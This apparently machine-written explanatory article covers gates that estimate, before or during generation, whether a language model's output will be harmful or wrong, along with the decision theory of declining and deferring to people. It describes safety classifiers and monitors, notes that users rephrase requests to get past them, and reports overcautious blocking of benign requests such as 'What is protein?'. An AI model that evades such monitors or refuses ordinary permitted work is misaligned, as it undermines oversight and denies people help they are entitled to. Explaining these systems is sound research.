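# Predicting harmful or wrong AI outputs before they are generated

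## What a gate before generation does

A large language model is a program that writes a response to a user's text, called the prompt. Some responses are wrong, and some would help a person do harm. Companies and researchers have therefore built *gates*, components that estimate whether a response will be bad before the model generates it and then decide what happens to the request. A bad response can be unsafe or wrong. These faults have little in common, so a gate built to catch one may not catch the other. The part of a gate that makes the estimate is an *input-side predictor* if it uses only the prompt or the answering model's internal representation of the prompt.

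Gates already run in consumer products. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes automated checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one.

### The path of a request

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" Software splits this prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's *hidden state*, which represents the token in the context of the tokens before it. Each hidden state contains 2,560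 numbers in the model that *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) examines.

From the hidden state at the end of the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the system draws one. It appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ForeSight*, write the step as

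y_t ~ p_θ( · | x, y_<t )

where x is the prompt, y_<t the response so far and θ the model's parameters. Because these are random draws, the same prompt can produce a sound response once and a bad one the next time. An operator can remove most of the randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the system take the most probable token at every step.

A gate can act at four points along this path. The first is before the model runs, when the gate has only the text of the prompt. A *prompt classifier*, a model trained to label requests as allowed or disallowed under a written policy, can act at this point. So can an *assessor*, an external model trained on past results to predict whether another model will succeed on a new prompt. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built assessors by turning each question into 3,072 numbers with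 a separate text-embedding model, then training a classifier on which questions a given model had answered correctly.

Once the model has read the prompt, its hidden states exist although it has not yet written a word. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on those hidden states, can use them. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used about the simplest probe possible. They averaged the hidden states of the questions a model went on to answer correctly, averaged those of the questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction w. A new question with hidden state h then gets the score

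score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint of the two averages. The score measures how far the question lies towards the "will be correct" side. Fitting w took under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and applying it costs almost nothing next to writing an answer.

A gate can also run after the first few tokens, when generation has begun but the user may not have seen anything yet. Wang and colleagues use the hidden states right after the first generated token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to wrong answers, 48 tokens into the model's reasoning. It separates out the cases in which the model has already stated its answer, because a probe could then evaluate that answer instead of predicting whether a future one will be wrong.

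Last, a gate can wait for the full response. It then has all the evidence, but the system has already generated the whole text, which it may discard. An *exchange classifier*, which reads the response together with the conversation that led to it, can act at several of these points. The version that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built at Anthropic, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first assesses the prompt by itself and then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model produces them.

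For gates that work on text, Mishra and colleagues reduce the choice of when to check to one number, k, the number of response tokens available to the gate. The gate has only the prompt at k = 0, and the prompt and the full response at the largest k. Raising k gives the gate more evidence, but it takes more computing time and, if the text is streamed, increases the risk that a user reads something harmful before the gate stops the response. A system can replace that risk with a short delay by holding back the first k tokens until the first check has passed.

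### Three questions about one request

People often confuse three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether this model's response to it will be harmful, and whether the response will be wrong. The Wi-Fi prompt shows that these questions can have different answers.

In the illustration by Mishra and colleagues, two models receive the same request for a way into someone else's network. One declines and offers an alternative, while the other starts listing steps. The *prompt harmfulness* is the same for both models, because the request is harmful under a policy against intrusion whichever model receives it. The *outcome*, whether a given model's actual response is bad, differs. Suppose the second model's steps rely on a router setting that no longer exists. Its response is still unsafe because it complies with a harmful request, and it is also wrong because the steps would not work.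 A gate for harm and a gate for error should both flag that response, for unrelated reasons. The first model's refusal is safe and contains nothing to mark right or wrong.

The three questions also need different evidence to train and test a predictor. For prompt harmfulness, a label on the prompt is enough, but for harmful responses, someone has to run the particular model and judge what it wrote. Mishra and colleagues used another language model as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of two human annotators on 1,050 prompt–response pairs. Wang and colleagues used three judge models and kept only the cases on which all three agreed, which gives cleaner labels but drops the borderline cases that a working gate would have to handle. Labeling a response as wrong requires an answer key or a test. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared answers with known correct ones, and *Code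 Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* scored programs as pass or fail on 444 coding tasks.

A model can correctly classify a request as harmful and still give a toxic response. *Prefix Probing* (2025) describes an experiment in which models first classified requests as harmful or not and then responded to them. On roughly 5% of the harmful requests, the model classified the request correctly but still wrote a toxic response.

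### What can happen to a request

The simplest thing a gate can do is let the model answer. It can also refuse, using a separate classifier that blocks the request regardless of what the model would have written. A model may also decline because of its training, but that refusal is not the work of a gate. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that both kinds arrive under the same "refusal" code, and that another field identifies the classifier responsible.

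*Fallback* is an option between those extremes, in which a less capable model answers a flagged request. For instance, Anthropic's Opus 5 can pass requests for help with offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. If the block comes before any output, the reply starts with the weaker model's text. If it comes midway, the partial response stays and the weaker model continues from it, in the fallback that Bricken and colleagues describe.

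A system can also take into account who sent a request. Anthropic lets security professionals and life-science organisations apply for verified status, which loosens some restrictions on their later requests. Verification helps because it is often impossible to tell from a request's wording whether the sender defends networks or attacks them.

People can be involved in several ways. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a task when the model's actions look unauthorised, and may then prompt the user to review the action before the task continues. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes automated classifiers working alongside human reviewers to identify and block harmful material. In other designs, a person takes over the case and answers it instead of checking the machine.

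A lightweight gate can also send a suspicious request to a gate that uses more compute, without the user seeing it. Cunningham and colleagues tested a system whose lightweight first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to a stronger one. A false alarm by the first classifier then uses some extra compute instead of causing a refusal, so its designers could set it to flag requests more readily.

### Counting a gate's mistakes

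Most gates give each request a score and flag those at or above a *threshold* chosen by an operator. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless requests but misses more that would lead to a bad output. The invented counts below show one gate at two thresholds, on 1,000 requests, 100 of which would lead to a bad output.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs flagged | 80 | 50 |
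| Bad outputs let through (misses) | 20 | 50 |
| Good outputs flagged (false alarms) | 90 | 18 |
| Good outputs let through | 810 | 882 |
| Precision | 47% | 74% |
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |

A *false alarm* is a flagged request that was harmless or that the model would have answered well. A *miss* is a bad output that the gate lets through. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that were correctly flagged, 80 out of 170 at the lower threshold. *Recall* is the share of bad outputs that the gate catches, 80 out of 100. The *false positive rate* is the share of good cases that the gate flags, 90 out of 900.

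Accuracy is a poor measure of a gate's usefulness. At the lower threshold, the gate classifies about 890 of 1,000 requests correctly, but a gate that never flagged anything would classify about 900 correctly. Many papers instead report the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). F1 is 0.59 at the lower threshold and 0.60 at the higher one, so it is almost the same for a gate that misses a fifth of the bad outputs as for one that misses half.

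Operators often start by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their stronger classifier so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic at first chose to accept a great many false alarms in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very probably benign requests that the classifier blocks along with the dangerous ones. In June 2026, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI encountered the early version of these safeguards. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to trigger a switch to a weaker model.

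Researchers compare gates without fixing a threshold by plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the *AUROC*. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, here a bad output, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0. The probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* scores 0.881 before the model writes any code, which means that given one task the model will pass and one it will fail, the probe ranks the pair correctly about 88 times in 100. Prompt length alone scores 0.657, so the baseline for this probe is 0.657 rather than 0.5. The probe that *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* applies after 48 tokens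 scores 0.758.

Plotting precision against recall gives a second curve, and the area under it is the *AUPRC*. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are positive, which is 0.10 in the table. They recommend AUPRC when positives are rare, because precision falls as the base rate falls even if the gate has not changed, and AUROC does not reflect this drop.

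McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute that rarity is the right reason to prefer it. They prove that

AUROC = 1 − E[ FPR(t) ]

AUPRC = 1 − P(negative) · E[ FPR(t) / P(score > t) ]

where FPR(t) is the false positive rate at threshold t and the average E runs over the scores of the positive cases. The only difference that depends on the gate is the division by P(score > t), the share of all cases scoring above t. That share is small when t is high, so AUPRC punishes false alarms among the top scores most heavily. This suits an operator for whom false alarms are the expensive mistake. Where a single miss could be catastrophic, the cases that matter most are the dangerous requests with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight.

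Neither area shows whether the scores work as probabilities. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and so both areas, exactly as they were.

### Four views of where the gate belongs

Researchers who study *selective prediction* and *learning to defer* hold that a system should decline a case, or hand it to a person, when the model is likely to get it wrong. José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who have developed assessors, argue that a model's failures are regular enough to predict from the prompt. Work on probes also uses the model's hidden states as evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI screen their products for requests they consider too dangerous to answer. Mishra and colleagues argue instead that harm lies in what a model writes, so a gate should let the model start writing and judge the output. Anthropic's exchange classifier does both, screening the prompt and then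 monitoring the response.

Much of the disagreement is about how far the prompt determines whether the output will be harmful or wrong. If it mostly does, waiting for the response wastes computation and exposes users to harmful text, but if it does so only slightly, a gate at the prompt turns away many people whom the model would have served safely and well. A rule such as "decline when the chance of error exceeds 10%" also needs accurate probabilities, and scores that rank prompts well may still be inaccurate as probabilities. When a gate screens for harm, people may rewrite their requests until one gets through, which is rarely a problem when the aim is to protect honest users from wrong answers. The views also differ on how serious a false alarm is, since a wrongly flagged user may get no answer or just one from a weaker model. Handing a case to a person helps only if that person, with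 the time and information available, does better than the model would have.

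## The case for declining or handing over when error is likely

The theory of declining uncertain cases comes from work on machines that read print. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow was working on systems that recognise numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Smudges and electrical noise made some misreadings unavoidable, so Chow gave the system the option of rejecting a character and worked out when it should do so. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints Chow's 1957 paper and its 1970 sequel, in which a rejected character goes to a second scan or to manual inspection.

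### Chow's rule

Chow assigned a penalty to every decision the system could make. The penalty could differ from one mistake to another, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less damage than reading it as a nine. An error had to carry a larger penalty than a rejection, and a rejection a larger penalty than a correct reading.

Two costs are enough to derive the rule. Let a bad output cost L, let withholding the output cost c, and let a good output cost nothing. If p is the probability that the output will be bad, then

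expected cost of answering = pL

cost of withholding = c

Withholding is cheaper when pL is greater than c, so the system should

withhold when p > c/L

With L = 100 and c = 2, the threshold is 2%. A request with a 3% chance of a bad output has an expected loss of 3 if the model answers it and a loss of 2 if it doesn't, so the gate should withhold. At a 1% chance, the model should answer. The gate turns away requests that the model would get right 97 times in 100 because a bad output is treated as fifty times worse than no output. If a bad output were only five times worse, the threshold would be 20%.

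The derivation works for unsafe outputs as well as wrong ones. Most of the research that builds on it is about wrong answers.

The invented figures below apply the rule to 1,000 requests, again with L = 100 and c = 2.

| Requests | Chance that the answer is wrong | Expected cost of answering all | Cost of withholding all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 easy | 0.5% | 350 | 1,400 |
| 200 harder | 3% | 600 | 400 |
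| 100 hardest | 20% | 2,000 | 200 |

Answering every request gives a total loss of 2,950, and withholding every answer gives a loss of 2,000. Chow's rule answers the easy requests and withholds answers to the other 300, for a total loss of 950, but about 274 of those 300 answers would have been correct.

Rejections also become less useful as they multiply. Withholding the 100 hardest answers prevents 20 errors, one for every five answers withheld. The next 200 prevent only six, one for every 33, and the easy ones prevent one error for every 200. Chow's 1970 paper proves the general version: if E is the share of all cases that the system gets wrong and R the share it rejects, then at threshold t

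dE/dR = −t

The system should therefore keep rejecting until one more rejection prevents only c/L of an error, which is one in fifty here.

The same paper shows that if the probabilities are exact, an operator can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. In the example, the error rate when the system answers everything is 0.1 × 20% + 0.2 × 3% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 2.95%. In a later paper in the same collection, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tried this with probabilities estimated from samples, and the method underestimated the true error.

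Inexact probabilities also affect the rule itself, but only when they put a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the system answers whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. A classifier can therefore learn which side of the threshold a case falls on without estimating the probability. Near the threshold, a smaller error can change the decision. If a gate underestimates the chance of error by half for every request in the table, it scores the 200 harder requests at 1.5% and answers them all, which raises the total cost from 950 to 1,150.

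*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), also considers the rule unsuitable for confidence scores estimated from data. Every gate for a language model relies on such scores, so Chow's rule is best treated as an ideal that practical gates approximate.

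### Coverage and selective risk

An operator who cannot put a number on L or c can still measure how many requests a gate lets through and how often the answers to them are wrong. Let a(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it declines, and let ℓ(x) be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage = E[ a(x) ]

selective risk = E[ ℓ(x) · a(x) ] / E[ a(x) ]

where E is the average over all cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In the invented example, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 2.95%. Declining the hardest 100 requests lowers coverage to 90% and risk to 1.06%, and declining the harder 200 as well gives 70% and 0.5%.

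Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. The curve is flat if the scores carry no information, because the gate then declines right and wrong answers at the same rate. If the scores rank every wrong answer as more doubtful than every right one, risk falls to zero once the gate has declined all the wrong ones, at about 97% coverage in the example. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this perfect ordering as the upper bound for real systems.

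El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the end of the curve where the risk is exactly zero. A system can reach zero risk by declining every case, so they asked whether it could answer some cases and still be certain never to err. They assumed that a known set of candidate rules contains one that labels every case correctly. Their strategy keeps all the rules that fit the training examples and answers a new case only if those rules agree on it. The correct rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer cannot be wrong.

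Suppose a system has to learn a cut-off, a whole number between 1 and 100, where the right label is "yes" for numbers at or above it and "no" for numbers below it. If the highest "no" in the training examples is 40 and the lowest "yes" is 47, the cut-off could be any of the seven numbers from 41 to 47. All seven give the same label for each number up to 40 and each number from 47 upwards, so the system answers those. It declines 41 to 46, where the label depends on which cut-off is right.

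For a finite set of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove an upper limit on the share of cases declined, which shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. No other strategy that makes no errors can answer more cases. With infinitely many rules, the guarantee can fail. They construct data on which a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, must decline every case to be sure of making no errors. It can answer more cases on better-behaved data, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters.

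None of this applies directly to a language model that samples its answers, because no rule based only on the prompt can predict every random draw.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, settled for a guarantee that holds with high probability. They started with an image classifier that was already trained and scored its confidence by the highest probability it gave to any label. They then ranked several thousand labelled images by this score and searched for a threshold that would keep the error rate below a chosen target while answering as many cases as possible. For each threshold they tried, they counted the n images above it and the k of those that the classifier got wrong, and solved

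Σ_{j=0}^{k} (n choose j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

for b. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors among n images if the true error rate is b. When δ is small, a true error rate above b would make a result this good very unlikely, so b serves as an upper bound. The search tries several thresholds, and the method divides δ among them to keep the overall chance of failure below the chosen level.

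With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ. For a single threshold and δ = 0.001, an operator needs 342 answers, all correct, to certify an error rate of 2%. Certifying 0.1% takes about 6,900, so guaranteeing very low error rates is a lot of work where people have to mark the answers.

Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 throughout and tested the result on images they had held back. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet is larger and harder to classify.

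| Task | Guaranteed maximum error | Measured error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, five guesses allowed | 2% | 1.89% | 59.4% |
| ImageNet, one guess allowed | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |

The bound held in every reported test, but on the harder tasks the classifier had to decline most of the images. The error rate also depended on the choice of score. On ImageNet with one guess, at 60% coverage, the highest label probability gave an error rate of 10%, while a more elaborate score, based on how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave more than 20%.

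The guarantee assumes that future cases come independently from the same distribution as the labelled ones. An operator who sets a threshold on last month's questions loses the guarantee when users start asking about something new or when the model changes. Conformal methods, which give related guarantees, make a similar assumption. The 2025 paper on selective classifiers questions the usefulness of such formal results more generally, because theory that assumes ideal models or unlimited data gives little guidance on improving a particular model trained on finite data.

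### Handing over to someone who can also be wrong

Chow's rule treats the cost of a rejection as fixed. That is reasonable if the system simply declines, but a person who takes over the case may also get it wrong. Let h be the probability that the person makes an error on this case, and let c now be the cost of the person's time. Then

expected cost of answering = pL

expected cost of deferring = c + hL

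and the system should

defer when pL > c + hL

Dividing by L gives p − h > c/L, so the person's error rate must be lower than the model's by enough to make up for the time they spend. Suppose p = 0.10, L = 100 and c = 2. The expected loss from answering is 10. If the person errs on 5% of such cases, the expected loss from deferring is 2 + 5 = 7, so the system should defer. If the person errs on 9%, the expected loss from deferring is 11, so the model should answer, even though it is more likely than the person to be wrong. The two options have equal expected loss when the person errs on 8% of cases.

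The relevant h is the person's error rate on cases like this one. A reviewer who errs on 4% of all cases may err on 9% of those that are hard for the model, and h is then 0.09. The system may also be able to decline. If leaving the user without an answer carries a loss of 8, the system should still defer at h = 0.05 but decline at h = 0.09, where the other two options carry losses of 10 and 11.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a system to choose between deciding a case itself and handing it over. Its example is a model that detects melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on its confidence would pass those cases on. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide anyway.

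Their training loss adds up the errors of whoever makes each decision:

loss = Σ_i [ (1 − s_i) · ℓ(y_i, model's prediction) + s_i · ℓ(y_i, person's decision) ]

Here y_i is the correct label for case i, s_i is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and ℓ is the penalty for a mistake. If the person's penalty is the same in every case, the second term becomes a fixed penalty for each deferral and the problem reduces to Chow's.

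Madras and colleagues tested a system that learns when to defer to a person, using data on criminal reoffending and health insurance records. They had no records of real people's decisions, so they trained a second model to simulate the person and gave it information that the first model lacked. In one experiment, they reversed 30% of the simulated person's decisions on one group, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The system deferred fewer cases from that group and more from the other. At its best, it was more accurate than either the first model or the simulated person alone. But the simulated person's errors followed one simple pattern, which is easy to learn, and real reviewers may be much less predictable.

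### Treating "hand over" as one more answer

The number of mistakes a system makes is very hard to minimise directly, because it jumps by whole errors when a decision changes. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. The surrogate should be *consistent*, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of mistakes.

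Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a consistent loss for problems with any number of labels. They added one more label, written ⊥, which stands for "hand over". For an input x, the network gives a score g to each ordinary label and to ⊥. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

q_k(x) = exp( g_k(x) ) / Σ_j exp( g_j(x) )

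where the sum runs over all the labels, including ⊥. The loss for a case with correct label y and expert's answer m is

loss = −log q_y(x) − 1[m = y] · log q_⊥(x)

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high value. In the second term, 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not, so this term favors a high value for "hand over" (⊥) only on cases the expert got right. All the values sum to one, so a higher value for ⊥ leaves less for the ordinary labels. In use, the system defers if the value for ⊥ is at least as high as that of every ordinary label.

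Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this loss leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best label. This is p ≥ h, the earlier deferral rule without the term for the person's time. They note that a penalty for consulting the expert is easy to add.

They also argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together, because a small model that cannot learn everything does better when it concentrates on the cases the expert gets wrong. In an artificial test with linear models, joint training beat a system that trained the two parts separately and compared their confidence by an average of 6.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who knew five of the ten categories perfectly and guessed at the rest, joint training on 2,000 images reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate training.

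Another of their experiments shows what happens when a system isn't penalized for using human time. They simulated an ordinary annotator from real people's labels of CIFAR-10 images, and this annotator alone was right on 95.2% of images. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy and sent 48% of the images to the annotator. The system that compared confidence scores reached 95.1% and sent about 21%. An operator would have to decide whether 1.2 points of accuracy justify more than twice as much human work.

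Combining a fair expert with a classifier can also produce a system that is less fair than either, which auditing the two separately would miss. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often innocuous tweets in African-American English were flagged as hateful or offensive than other innocuous tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that chose between them by comparing confidence.

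Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a flaw in the numbers this loss produces. If the expert is right with probability e, the best value for the extra label is

q_⊥ = e / (1 + e)

so the system's estimate of e is q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥). An expert who is always right should produce q_⊥ = 0.5, but nothing in the training keeps the network from going higher. At q_⊥ = 0.6, the estimate says that the expert is right with probability 1.5. In a CIFAR-10 test, 39.4% of the images received an impossible "probability" above 1.

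Their repair replaces the shared total with a separate yes-or-no question for each label and another for whether the expert will be right. The estimate of e is then

e = 1 / (1 + exp( −g_⊥(x) ))

which always lies between 0 and 1. On the same test, the average gap between the estimated and actual accuracy of the expert fell from 7.6 percentage points, after capping the impossible values at 1, to 3.0. The new loss is also consistent, and its accuracy in their experiments was at least comparable. The repair is useful to an operator who wants to change c or L after training, because p − h > c/L requires actual probabilities for the model and the person.

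These methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which is rarely possible with a large language model. The company that deploys it may have no access to its training data or may be unable to afford retraining. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes the *two-stage* alternative, in which the predictors stay fixed and only the deferral rule is trained. An operator can run the model on past requests, mark its answers, collect a person's answers to the same requests, and train a small model to predict whether answering or handing over will give the lower loss. The operator gives up the gain from joint training, because the fixed language model cannot specialise in the cases people find hard.

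### What changes for language models

Chow's machine calculated a probability for each possible character and used these probabilities both to choose a character and to measure how doubtful the choice was. A language model assigns probabilities to single tokens. Multiplying them along a response gives the probability of that exact wording, which is a poor guide to whether the content is right, because a correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways, each improbable, and a popular misconception can be very probable. The estimate of p has to come from another source, such as the assessors and probes that work from the prompt.

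Agreement between several answers to the same question can also help predict errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) discusses this signal, known as self-consistency, for systems that either accept a model's answer or send the query to a human expert. If five attempts give five different dates for a battle, at least four are wrong. The model has to generate those attempts first, so a system can use self-consistency to decide whether to show the user an answer, but not to save the computation needed to generate it.

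Open-ended answers also remove a limit on p. With two labels, the better guess is right at least half the time, so *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* requires withholding to be less than half as bad as an error, since otherwise the system should never withhold. A language model asked for an obscure citation may be wrong almost every time, so withholding can be worthwhile even when it is nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

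L also varies. A wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong film recommendation, and one false detail in a long summary may matter little. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation lets the loss depend on the case and the answer, but someone still has to assign those losses, and few datasets of language-model answers include them.

A gate for a language model can usually send a request to several recipients. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) includes both human specialists and larger, more expensive models among them. The deferral rule extends to this case. If recipient j costs c_j to consult and has error rate h_j on the request, the system should choose the recipient with the lowest c_j + h_j L. The invented figures below show how the choice depends on the stakes.

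| Recipient | Cost of consulting | Error rate | Expected cost, L = 100 | Expected cost, L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| Larger model | 0.5 | 6% | 6.5 | 1.7 |
| Human specialist | 4 | 1% | 5 | 4.2 |

The specialist is the best of the three choices when the penalty for an error is 100, but when the penalty is 20, the larger model is the best and the specialist is the worst.

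Adding recipients makes training data harder to collect, because the standard method requires every recipient to answer every training example so that the system can learn which would have done best. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) selects which recipients to consult on each example, but the system then has to learn from incomplete information. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* addresses the case where a few recipients are best for most requests. If a large general model is the right choice 95% of the time, a system can look accurate by always choosing it and never learn which requests need a specialist.

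Deferring to a person is also harder to justify when many requests are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* models the experts as a queue with limited capacity, in which each new deferral delays those that follow. In the example with p = 0.10 and h = 0.05, deferring is worthwhile when c is below 5. If c starts at 2 and rises by 0.5 for every request already waiting, the system should defer only when fewer than six are waiting. The system may therefore handle the same request differently depending on how long the queue is.

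The queue also slows learning. The system in that paper starts without a trained deferral rule and learns from the experts' answers as it runs. It receives the correct answer to a deferred query only after an expert has answered it, and each query it defers in order to learn uses expert time that another query might need more.

### When the costs and error rates are unknown

One objection to rules that compare L, c and h is that operators rarely know these values. Geifman and El-Yaniv raise this themselves with the example of a self-driving car, where it is hard to say how bad disengaging the autopilot is relative to a driving error. For a chatbot, the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it, which the company usually never learns.

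One reply is that the rule for withholding needs only the ratio c/L, and that any threshold implies one, even if nobody has written it down. A company whose gate declines to answer once the chance of error reaches 10% is acting as if a wrong answer were ten times as bad as no answer, and stating that ratio at least lets people argue about it.

Another option is to set a limit on either risk or coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), an operator can set the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize that risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) studies the version with a fixed risk. A regulator might require an error rate below 2%, for instance, while a hospital with enough staff to review 200 cases a day has in effect already set its minimum coverage.

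These targets don't require an operator to weigh errors against withheld answers, but they can lead to bad decisions about individual requests because selective risk is an average. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, a system that maximises coverage at a risk of 2% would answer all the easy and harder requests, which have an average error rate of only 1.06%. It could also answer 47 of the hardest requests, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, before the average reached 2%. At L = 100 and c = 2, the total loss would be 1,996, more than twice the loss under Chow's rule and almost the same as the loss from withholding everything. An operator who sets a target for the average should therefore also limit the risk of error on each request.

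The need to know the person's error rate is harder to avoid. Fixing the coverage determines how many cases go to a person, but doesn't show whether the person will do better on them. The best solution is to measure the person's error rate on a sample. In their experiment with the simulated annotator, Mozannar and Sontag used human labels for 5,000 images to train a model that predicted when the annotator would err, then applied its predictions to 50,000 images without such labels. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Both approaches require correct answers to check people's decisions against, and these are scarce in areas where experts disagree.

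An operator only needs to measure h precisely enough to tell which side of the break-even point it is on. With p = 0.10 and c/L = 0.02, that point is 8%, so an operator who knows that reviewers err on 2% to 5% of flagged cases can defer with confidence. If the plausible range is 5% to 9%, the operator can't tell whether to defer until someone checks more of the reviewers' decisions.

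## The case that a model's failures can be forecast from the prompt

Every rule for declining or deferring requires an estimate of p, the probability that the output will be bad. In a research programme called Predictable AI, José Hernández-Orallo, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Lexin Zhou and their colleagues argue that a second system can estimate p from the prompt. An error may look random only because nobody has found the pattern yet, and a system trained on a model's past failures can learn such patterns.

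In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) use two self-driving systems to explain why predictable failures matter for safety. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other performs better overall, but its driver can't tell when it will fail. They consider the first system safer because its driver knows when to take the wheel. On this view, someone choosing between language models should consider how predictable each model's errors are as well as how many it makes.

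The same methods could in principle forecast unsafe outputs, but the evidence below is about wrong answers.

### Learning from a record of results

Developers train an assessor on a model's marked answers to thousands of prompts. The assessor is a function a that estimates

a(x) ≈ P( v = 1 | x )

where x is the prompt and v is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of error is then p = 1 − a(x). An assessor doesn't need the model's hidden states, so a company can build one for a model that it rents from another company.

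Many assessors start from an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. To test this approach, Pacchiardi and colleagues took the results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions, and combined four kinds of embedding with three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. They scored each model jointly with its assessor, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. Their main measure is a pair's coverage at a fixed limit on selective risk.

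The results were poor. Most assessors had an AUROC close to 0.5, which is what guessing would give, and only a few came near 0.7. The best pairs did well when the limit on errors was 20%, but the most accurate model already answered 75% of the questions correctly, so reaching that limit took little filtering. At a limit of 10%, the share of accepted questions dropped sharply, and at limits below 5% it was close to zero. The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks they had not been trained on.

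Pacchiardi and colleagues published these as baselines for others to beat, and the multiple-choice format makes prediction harder. A model that guesses the right letter gets the same mark as one that knows the answer, which adds noise that no assessor can predict. People don't seem to be much better at this task. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge by Nicholas Carlini in which people who tried to predict GPT-4's successes barely beat random guessing.

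### Rating what a task demands

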